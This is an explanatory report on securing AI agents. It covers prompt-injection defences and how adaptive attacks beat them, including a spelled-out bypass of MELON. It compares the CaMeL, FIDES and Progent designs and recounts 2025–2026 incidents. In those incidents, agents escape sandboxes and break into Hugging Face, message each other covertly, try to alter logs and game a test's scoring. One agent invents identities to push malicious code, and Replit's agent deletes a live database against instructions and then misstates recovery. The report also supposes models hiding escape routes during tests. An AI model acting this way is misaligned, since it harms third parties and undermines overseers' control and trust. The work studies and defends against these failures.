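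The bounding argument assumes that the component is already acting against its owner's interests, so it applies whatever the cause. A mail sorter may do so because an intruder controls it, because an email misled it, or because of a goal it acquired in training. The limit on the owner's loss is the same in each case.

Skill matters because it affects q, the chance that the boundary fails. The part of OpenSSH that handles strangers' data cannot look for a way out by itself, so an intruder has to supply the expertise. A language model has its own expertise, so an attacker may need only a persuasive sentence to get it to search the sandbox for flaws, much as other models have searched Chrome. An unchanged sandbox that contained last year's model may therefore fail to contain this year's.

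Copies of a model also share its faults. In the earlier example of ten components, there is about an 18% chance of some loss, usually a tenth of the total value, if boundaries are perfect and takeovers are independent. Suppose instead that all ten components run the same model, and there is a 2% chance that a fault in its goals makes every copy act against the owner. The expected loss is still 2% of the total, but it now comes from a 2% chance of losing everything. Dividing a system among copies of one model therefore protects it much better against a single misleading email than against a fault in training.

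A model that acts on its own goals would also make live attacks less informative. Developers can tell a model to break out of its sandbox and see whether it succeeds, but such a model might leave an escape route unused during the test so that developers don't close it. The developers would also need other skilled attackers, or evidence that the model had used its full ability.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

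Developers can train a model to refuse malicious instructions or add a filter to detect them. If nothing else stops a harmful action, the model or filter becomes part of the trusted computing base, even though its behaviour is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues compare it to a reference monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting past such a monitor at least once. If ordinary code outside the model enforces a £50 payment cap, that code will block a £51 payment however an email is worded. Systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent use this kind of external enforcement to restrict what agents can do.

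Defences inside the model often looked strong because researchers tested them on fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. Some of these were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model.

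Nasr and colleagues used a program that proposed attacks, scored them, and modified the most promising ones for the next round. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences. Most of the twelve defences had reportedly stopped almost all attacks when first tested, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
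|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign a reported 2%. Many of the new attacks looked harmless. One was a supposed new company policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to also delete a "temporary tracking file". A filter can hardly block such text without also blocking many genuine office messages.

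Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker evade it, as an attack on MELON shows. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as coming from the material rather than the user. The attackers planted instructions in the material and added a sentence telling any system that was only summarising to ignore them. The harmful tool call then appeared only in the normal run, so MELON found no match.

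On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together broke every case.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Many real attackers have neither, so the figures do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Several of the researchers had helped design CaMeL, which puts its limits outside the model, although others worked for companies that train models. The study still refutes the original claims of near-total protection, because someone who knows a defence can get past it. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

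### What better-trained models add

Some developers now publish results for repeated attacks on their own models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of an Anthropic model from late 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

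If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, about 38% of attackers would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The lower figure of 63% suggests the model resists some attacks much better than others, so repetition does not always help. But it also shows how misleading a single attempt can be.

Resistance depends on the setting too. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for its next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If the coding attempts were independent, 200 failures are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt.

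Models have continued to improve since then. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, although in some cases it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Cheaper models have also improved. Pogorelec (2026) reports progress by Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

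Developers have also changed how they train for resistance. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, so that it could find and fix weaknesses before wider release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models already did so well on common robustness tests that the tests revealed little. This approach answers part of the criticism from Nasr and colleagues, who had noted that, in image recognition, training produced real resistance only when it included new attacks optimised against the model, and then only against the types of attack used in training.

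The strongest reason to keep improving models is that external limits cannot prevent harm from permitted actions, such as paying a forged invoice that is under the spending cap. Only the model's or the owner's judgement can stop that. Better training may also make a model less likely to test its limits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than other recent ones to act outside the boundaries it is given.

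The benefits of training a model and limiting it from outside multiply, like those of fixing bugs and splitting programs, but only if the boundaries stay as reliable as before. They may be less reliable if the new model is also better at escaping them.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about which defence can support a guarantee. According to Narisetty and colleagues, even OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. Reducing the rate of successful attacks does not limit the damage from the next one. A lower rate may be enough for an assistant that drafts replies for its owner to check. But if the assistant controls a company's bank account, a single successful attack could be ruinous, so the limit on damage has to come from outside the model.

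Even so, the outside limits available today may not be reliable. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested them mostly on fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made the twelve defences look strong. Ordinary code is probably harder to fool than a model trained to refuse, but an attacker can still look for a harmful action that the rules allow.

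## Agent designs that enforce limits outside the model

Suppose the email assistant's owner types "pay the invoice in my latest email", and an attacker wrote that email. It contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the owner's latest bank statement to a stranger, and an invoice that looks like her electrician's but has the attacker's account number. Three recent designs, CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, each use ordinary software to decide which tool calls go ahead. They differ in what that software checks, and therefore in how much of the attack they would stop.

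### CaMeL: a plan written before the email is opened

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models, as Ma, Li and colleagues explain in *AutoDojo* (2026). One model plans and never reads untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text and cannot call tools. They would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program: fetch the latest email, extract the account number and the amount, and make the payment.
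2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email.
3. The reading model extracts the account number and the amount.
4. The interpreter records that both values came from the email. Before making the payment, it checks a policy on where each value may come from.
5. If the policy does not accept an account number from an email, the interpreter can ask the owner to confirm it.

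The planted sentence cannot add a step because the program was complete before either model read the email. The forged account number still reaches step 4, where only the policy or the owner can stop it.

Giving the reading model no tools applies least privilege, as OpenSSH does when it handles strangers' data in a process with almost no access. Checking every tool call is complete mediation. CaMeL also tags each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it, which Hardy's compiler did not do. CaMeL's designers call this record a capability.

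### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels every piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and another lists who may read it. FIDES doesn't need a complete program in advance. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time:

1. The planning model asks for the latest email.
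2. FIDES labels the body of the email as untrusted, stores it under a variable name, and shows the planning model only that name.
3. The planning model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to extract the account number and the amount. FIDES stores the answer under another name and labels it untrusted too.
4. The planning model requests a payment using the second name. FIDES fills in the hidden values and checks their labels against a policy.

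Under a strict policy, both the choice of tool and every value passed to it must be trusted, so FIDES refuses the payment. Under a looser policy, only the choice of tool must be free of untrusted influence, so the payment goes through even if the account number is forged. Costa and colleagues say the policies in their tests do not check the values passed to tools.

The planning model can also open a variable and read the email itself, but its working memory then becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks any later call that requires trust. This rule applies least privilege at each step. Narisetty and colleagues trace it to a data integrity model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977, in which a program that reads less trusted data loses the right to change more trusted data.

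Labels combine by set operations. If {owner, accountant} may read a bank statement and {owner, sister} may read a letter, only the intersection, {owner}, may read a text that draws on both. FIDES sends a message only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This rule would keep the bank statement from reaching a stranger even if the planted sentence misled the model.

FIDES can also limit how much information from a hidden email reaches the planning model. A yes-or-no answer from the isolated model carries at most one bit, and a choice among n options at most log₂ n bits. A designer could have the isolated model choose the payee from the owner's eight approved suppliers, which would convey at most three bits. The forged invoice could then make the assistant pay the wrong supplier, but not the attacker's account.

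The 2026 paper *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* classifies both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the *Dual LLM pattern*. Simon Willison proposed this pattern in 2023 to keep untrusted text away from the model that plans.

### Progent: rules for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and put a checkpoint between it and its tools. The agent reads the email in the normal way and may well be misled. What it can do about it depends on a list of rules:

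1. A second model reads the owner's request and writes the first rules, such as "allow reading the latest email". Software blocks any call that no rule allows.
2. The agent reads the email.
3. The rule-writing model decides, before seeing the email, whether its contents might matter for the rules. If so, it reads the email and proposes a change, such as allowing a payment of £180 to the account on the invoice.
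4. A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules with the new ones.
5. If the new rules allow anything extra, they take effect only after approval. Otherwise they take effect at once.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. A proposal P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P) and an expansion otherwise. Expansions need approval, so the agent's privileges never grow without it, even if the email has fooled both models.

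Progent combines complete mediation, fail-safe defaults and least privilege, and it applies separation of privilege by requiring approval to expand the rules. But its protection depends heavily on the initial rules. If the rule-writing model doesn't know the payee, it might begin by allowing payments to anyone. After reading the forged invoice, it could then limit payments to the attacker's account without anyone's approval, because that change narrows the rules.

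| Design | The planted order to forward the bank statement | The forged account number |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Cannot add a step to the program | Stopped only if the policy distrusts account numbers from emails |
| FIDES | Stays hidden from the planning model, and the statement's label rules out a stranger | Stopped only if the policy checks the values in a payment |
| Progent | Needs a wider rule, which somebody would have to approve | Gets through if the owner approves it, or if the first rules allowed any payee |

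All three designs handle the planted order well. A forged invoice is harder to handle, because the owner did ask the assistant to pay whatever the invoice said.

### Results on AgentDojo

The designers tested all three on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used for AgentSandbox. Within each of its four settings, such as banking, AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal, for a total of 629 test cases. The attacker's text arrives in something a tool returns, such as a bill or a calendar entry. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

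| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None of the kind it is meant to stop | 77%, against 84% unprotected | About 2.8 times as much text for the models to process |
| FIDES | 0, against 152 unprotected | 50%, against 84% unprotected | No overall figure |
| Progent | 1.0%, against 39.9% unprotected | Little change | No figure |

Narisetty and colleagues reported the CaMeL figures, and the FIDES completion rates are simple averages over the four settings. The designers used different models and policies, so the rows are not a ranking. CaMeL's result came from o3, a model trained to reason at length, while the FIDES and Progent results came from the older GPT-4o.

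Costa and colleagues also corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand. The benchmark counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but the researchers judged that none had succeeded. Such errors can occur because the benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful even though the policy blocked the call.

With its policy switched off, FIDES completed 61% of tasks, so hiding data lowered completion by about 24 percentage points and the policy's refusals lowered it by another 11. GPT-4o often confused the variable names or made unnecessary calls. A stronger model, o1, raised completion on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so the loss from hiding data should shrink as models improve.

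Shi and colleagues tested Progent with every expansion of its rules approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When the initial rules stayed fixed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Allowing updates lowered this to 1.0%, because many updates narrowed the rules. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a user would have few requests to approve. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, because Progent is not meant to stop those.

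### When the attacker adapts

All these attacks were fixed in advance, so Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive one on Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. They ran the test three times on the first eight tasks in each of three settings.

Their adaptive attack targeted the rule-writing model. It tried to get the model to add a rule allowing the harmful action by presenting that action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

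| Setting | Unprotected | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the attacks' average success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This may be because the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording, chosen so that the rule-writing model would treat it as harmless, also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. They did not test an attack that uses only tools the rules already allow.

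With Progent, task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In office work, completion fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, although no attack had succeeded there even without Progent. GPT-4o probably writes better rules than a 7-billion-parameter model, which may explain why Shi and colleagues saw so little loss.

The three runs gave very similar results, but they repeated the same 24 tasks with the agent's randomness turned off, so the similarity is little evidence of how Progent would do on other tasks. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, whose security products rely on this kind of external enforcement, so a good result for Progent was in their interest.

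Ma and colleagues ran a larger test with five models and 389 cases from the banking, chat and travel settings. A program rewrote each attack up to six times, and its only feedback was how often the earlier versions had worked. The table gives averages over the five models. In this test, PIGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, removed only the sentences it flagged.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, worst model | Tasks completed |
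|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 22.8% | 52.4% | 73% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 9.8% | 28.0% | 44% |
| Progent | 2.9% | 3.6% | 7.7% | 67% |
| CaMeL | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 37% |

The PIGuard filter lost its perfect score once the attacks changed, while Progent and CaMeL performed almost the same as before. Some of the researchers had helped create PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. One attack used an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account number on it. No sentence in the bill read like an instruction, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid it. CaMeL stopped every attack in the banking setting on all five models.

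This is better evidence than the smaller study, though the attacker was far from the strongest possible. The attack program had no information about which defence was in use and had only six tries. In its practice runs against Progent, the rules were written by a cheaper model than the one used in the final test, so an attacker with access to the real system might do better.

CaMeL's completion rate was 37%, compared with 77% in its designers' own results. Ma and colleagues left out the office tasks and mostly used cheaper models, which may struggle to write a whole program in advance. Progent lost 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

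### Tasks that change along the way

Both CaMeL and Progent do much worse when an agent has to change its plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. The rest are like paying a bill in a named file, where the agent can list its steps before opening anything. The researchers wrote 60 harder tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life, which average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction it finds on the way, such as a shop's request to log in before checkout.

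With three commercial models, unprotected agents completed between 52% and 60% of these tasks. Agents protected by Progent completed between 7% and 25%, and CaMeL completed none, because its fixed program has no step for an instruction that appears partway through a task. No attack on CaMeL succeeded either, but an agent that took no actions would have had the same result.

Progent can change its rules, but its rule-writing model had to choose among about 33 tools instead of 20 and made more mistakes. Over a long task, these mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. Even if the rules are right for each step 90% of the time, independently, an agent gets through four steps in 66% of cases but seven in only 48%.

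Ma and colleagues also tried Progent on the same tasks with a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini. The agent completed only 6.7% of the tasks, and 12.7% of the adaptive attacks still succeeded.

AgentDyn shares some authors with an earlier rival system, DRIFT, which did better than Progent in the test, completing 30% to 37% of the tasks with the commercial models. Every AgentDyn task requires changing the plan by design, so the results do not show how often real users would run into the problem. None of these independent tests included FIDES, whose planning model can adjust its plan as long as it needs only short answers from untrusted text.

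### What a stricter pattern gives up

Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues catalogued arrangements like these in the 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. These patterns make an agent more secure by making it less general. Costa and colleagues measured this loss of generality by testing several arrangements with the same model on the same AgentDojo tasks.

| Arrangement | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Average tasks completed |
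|---|---|---|---|
| The planning model reads everything | No | 152 | 84% |
| The planning model reads everything | Yes | 0 | 42% |
| The planning model never reads untrusted text | Yes | 0 | 46% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50% |

Every design with policy checks stopped all the attacks, so these designs differ only in how much work the agent can do. An agent that reads everything soon loses permission to act, while one that never reads untrusted text can still act but cannot even summarise an email. FIDES does somewhat better than both by using an isolated model to read untrusted text. The best design depends on the task. For travel bookings, the agent that read everything did best, because the policy still allowed it to use many of the tools it needed after it had read untrusted text.

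Developers can also hide tools from the agent until it needs them. Agents using AgentDojo's tool filter, which chooses the tools once at the start, completed at most 8% of the tasks in AgentDyn because the filter removed tools they needed later. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes choosing the tools again at every step.

In their method, each tool comes with a description of what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. Software searches for the path to the goal with the lowest score:

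score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

Each step adds 1 to a route's score, plus its risk multiplied by λ, and the software chooses the route with the lowest score. The risk is 0 for reading, 1 for a reversible change, and 4 for something irreversible, such as a payment. With the default λ of 2, the risk of an irreversible step adds 8 to the score, so the software chooses a harmless route unless it is more than eight steps longer.

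A risky tool on the chosen path still stays hidden until a trusted source has confirmed the required facts. For the email assistant, the payment tool might appear only after the owner has confirmed the payee. Progent would refuse a premature payment, whereas here the agent has no payment tool to call. In Iyer and Babu's own tests, planted text never got an agent to use a high-risk tool it was not yet authorised to see. The protection failed when planted text could forge the confirmation. It also doesn't prevent a payment of the wrong amount once the payment tool is visible, and it depends on someone describing every tool correctly.

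### Limits that remain by design

Sometimes untrusted text has to decide what the agent does. If the owner asks the assistant to add an event to her calendar whenever an email contains a meeting request, one bit from the isolated model is enough to choose the action. If she asks it to do everything on a shared to-do list, the text of the list determines the actions. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that the right tool calls depend on untrusted text in about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including 44% of the banking tasks. FIDES refused many of these tasks, as its designers intended. The usual alternative is to ask the user, which brings back approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these designs, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can do safely.

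None of the three designs guarantees that what the user reads is true. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm, and Progent checks only tool calls. In FIDES, a malicious email can make the isolated model return an empty summary, and could also make it state that the electrician has changed banks. If the owner then types the new account number herself, all three systems treat it as a trusted instruction.

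Information can leak through an agent's choices as well as through its messages. Suppose an agent opens one web page if a digit in a secret code is even and another if it is odd. The agent never sends the code, but the website's owner learns one bit of information about it. Twenty such choices can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) possibilities, enough to identify any six-digit code. FIDES does not block these leaks. To do so, it would have to forbid almost every outwardly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in CaMeL itself, one of which relied on an error that the attacker could trigger.

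The labels can be wrong from the start. All these systems trust what the user types, so an attacker can get hostile text treated as trusted by persuading the user to paste it in. Narisetty and colleagues also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. The AgentDojo results do not test the effect of wrong labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company setting up a real agent has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

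Progent relies heavily on rules that a model writes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text could get the model to loosen these rules during an update, and that people also make mistakes when they write rules by hand. The current version of Progent requires approval for any loosening. No attack succeeded in Shi and colleagues' tests with a human reviewer, but they assumed the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject a malicious address. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the testers who approved a dangerous command were not that careful.

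A person can also write fixed rules for Progent that apply to every task. Software checks these first, and no rule written by a model can permit what they forbid. If the owner's £50 limit is one of these fixed rules, the software blocks payment of a forged £180 invoice even when the rule-writing model has accepted the invoice and the owner has approved the payment without looking.

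## Limits on agents in deployment and the incidents that tested them

Rules for tool calls restrict an agent only when it acts through its tools. If an agent can also run programs, open network connections or use saved passwords, the people who deploy it have to limit those actions too. Incidents in 2025 and 2026 tested such limits. In one, agents spent weeks finding ways past them.

### How the email assistant's reach shrinks

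If the owner installs the assistant on her laptop and runs it under her own login, anyone who misleads it can use all her files and saved passwords, ten years of mail and the £8,000 in her bank account. She can reduce this access one layer at a time.

A *sandbox* keeps the assistant out of her other files and saved passwords. But the assistant still has to log in to her mail and her bank, and a thief who gets either password from it can use that password on any computer, outside the sandbox.

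*Separate accounts* limit what the assistant's logins can be used for. She gives the assistant its own mailbox, which receives invoices forwarded from her main one, and its own bank account, into which she pays £300 a month. The bank can also tell the assistant's payments from hers.

*Short-lived credentials* limit when the assistant can use those accounts. For each task, software outside the sandbox issues a credential that covers only the operations the task requires and expires after ten minutes. While sorting invoices, the assistant has no credential for payments. The software can also keep the credential and attach it to approved requests itself, much as OpenSSH's monitor signs with the server's key without releasing it.

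A *list of permitted network destinations* stops the assistant from contacting anything except the mail server and the bank. But a permitted destination may forward what it receives. The mail server delivers to anyone, so the list offers little protection unless the assistant's mailbox can send only to the owner.

*Reversible actions* and *logs* reduce the lasting loss without changing what the assistant can reach. The mail server might keep deleted messages for 30 days, and the bank might hold payments to new payees for a day. With a limit of £50 a day, a hijacked assistant could empty its account in six days. An owner who reads the log every evening would lose about £50, and could cancel even that payment if the bank were still holding it. These protections work only if the assistant cannot edit the log or permanently delete the messages.

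| Layers so far | What a hijacked assistant can still do |
|---|---|
| None | Use every file and password on the laptop, read ten years of mail and spend £8,000 |
| Sandbox | Read ten years of mail and spend £8,000 |
| Separate accounts | Read the forwarded invoices and spend £300 a month |
| Credentials for one task | The same, but only during tasks that require it |
| Permitted destinations | The same, but without sending the invoices to a stranger |
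| Reversible actions and logs | The same, until the owner notices and reverses what she can |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it kept the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection.

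The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched and stored packages. Unlike the agents, this service could reach the internet. Agents found flaws in the service and used them to make it request other pages on their behalf, which turned it into a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

The service also broke the principle of least common mechanism. Many sandboxes accessed it with the same credential, which let them write files as well as fetch packages. In May, without exploiting any flaw, agents began leaving one another notes there, at first to ask for missing files. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated without permission between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their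 investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Communication between agents made each sandbox weaker, because once one agent found a way out, the others could read how it was done. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.2% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰, or about 91%.

OpenAI missed several opportunities to stop this. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents obtained administrator access to the package service. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the package service unavailable. Responders then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the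 service and withdrew the shared credential. The leaders of incident response did not realise how significant the message board was, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They also rebuilt the message board, this time with folder names as the messages. On 9 July one agent took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead.

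Hugging Face's defences failed in a more familiar way. Its servers automatically open datasets that users upload. Agents found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset, then uploaded datasets that made the servers reveal secrets and run commands. The designers of OpenSSH and Chromium gave very few privileges to the components that read strangers' data, but at Hugging Face such a component held credentials for the production systems that serve customers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of connected servers). They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and copied four private code repositories.

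Some limits held. One agent took a server's temporary credentials, but these let it read only information about that server. Its requests for broader lists and secrets failed. Agents took over a customer's application on Modal's cloud computing platform because the application did not require a login, but they did not break through the isolation between that customer and the rest of the platform. Some agents tried to alter the records of their cheating, but OpenAI found that none of these attempts changed the logs available to its graders and monitors.

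On 19 July, agents exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from a container, a sandbox that shares the host machine's kernel. They then took control of a cluster inside OpenAI. An alert about this activity led OpenAI to stop the tests and, the next day, to connect its agents with the break-in that Hugging Face had publicly disclosed on 16 July.

The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the test's solutions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR and Redwood thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because they had a universal way of cheating within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. In either case, the limits had to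 work against agents that no outsider had misled.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software around its commercial models also made attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less common. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what the attack looked like. The alert of 27 June also shows that detection helps little if the people who receive the warning let the run continue.

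OpenAI has since removed the package service from these sandboxes and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing the affected credentials, tightening the rules for what may run on its clusters, and ensuring that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. Most of these remedies are old, and SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that the attacker used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy.

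### Agents that were allowed on the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

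| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer refused the change.

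No agent broke out of the sandbox, and AISI found no sign that any had tried. The agents did not need to, because the network connection was open. Limiting the connection to a list of permitted destinations would have blocked most of these actions, although an agent allowed to download code from a site can sometimes also post there. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

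The last barrier was a human maintainer, although human approval performed poorly in Anthropic's experiment. He was in a better position than someone supervising an agent because he was examining one proposed change to a project he knew, and refusing it would not delay any task of his own. The false identities were an attempt to defeat separation of privilege by making one agent look like several independent people. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

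The rate of 10 runs in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some tasks were set up wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI could not establish whether or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

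AISI has tightened its network controls. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the incident but no longer is.

### Connections left open by mistake

The three incidents in Anthropic's own security tests had a simpler cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude was told during the tests that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the real internet, where it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents violated the second premise of the argument for bounding damage, that a component's privileges are the ones its designers meant to grant.

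Logs helped Anthropic find the mistake sooner, but not by much. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. This search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious. A developer who had blocked outside connections and tested the block before each run would have had much less to search.

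Other developers had similar incidents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look for answers on GitHub.

### The deleted database at Replit

An agent can also cause serious damage with access that someone deliberately gave it. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software for its customers. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

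Nothing outside the model enforced Lemkin's instruction. The agent also used the same database for development and live data, so a command meant for one affected the other. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and offer a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases applies least privilege, and the planning mode would enforce an instruction like Lemkin's.

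The four groups of incidents put different layers to the test.

| Incident | Limit that was missing | Limit that failed | Limit that held | Did the harm use permitted access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Separate credentials for each sandbox | Package service, container, response to alerts | Direct network block, Modal's isolation, logs | Only for the message board |
| AISI | List of destinations, live monitoring | None known | Sandbox, human reviewer | Yes, for the network connection |
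| Anthropic's tests | A check that the network was closed | Network settings | Transcripts, which revealed the incidents later | No, the connection was a mistake |
| Replit | Separate live database | Instruction to stop making changes | Rollback | Yes |

Only the Hugging Face agents are known to have broken through the technical barriers around them. In the other cases, somebody had left the agent with more access than it needed. The value within the agent's reach, a term in the formula for expected loss, was therefore too high before anything tested the boundary. Simple measures, such as a second database or a test of the network settings, would have helped more than a stronger sandbox.

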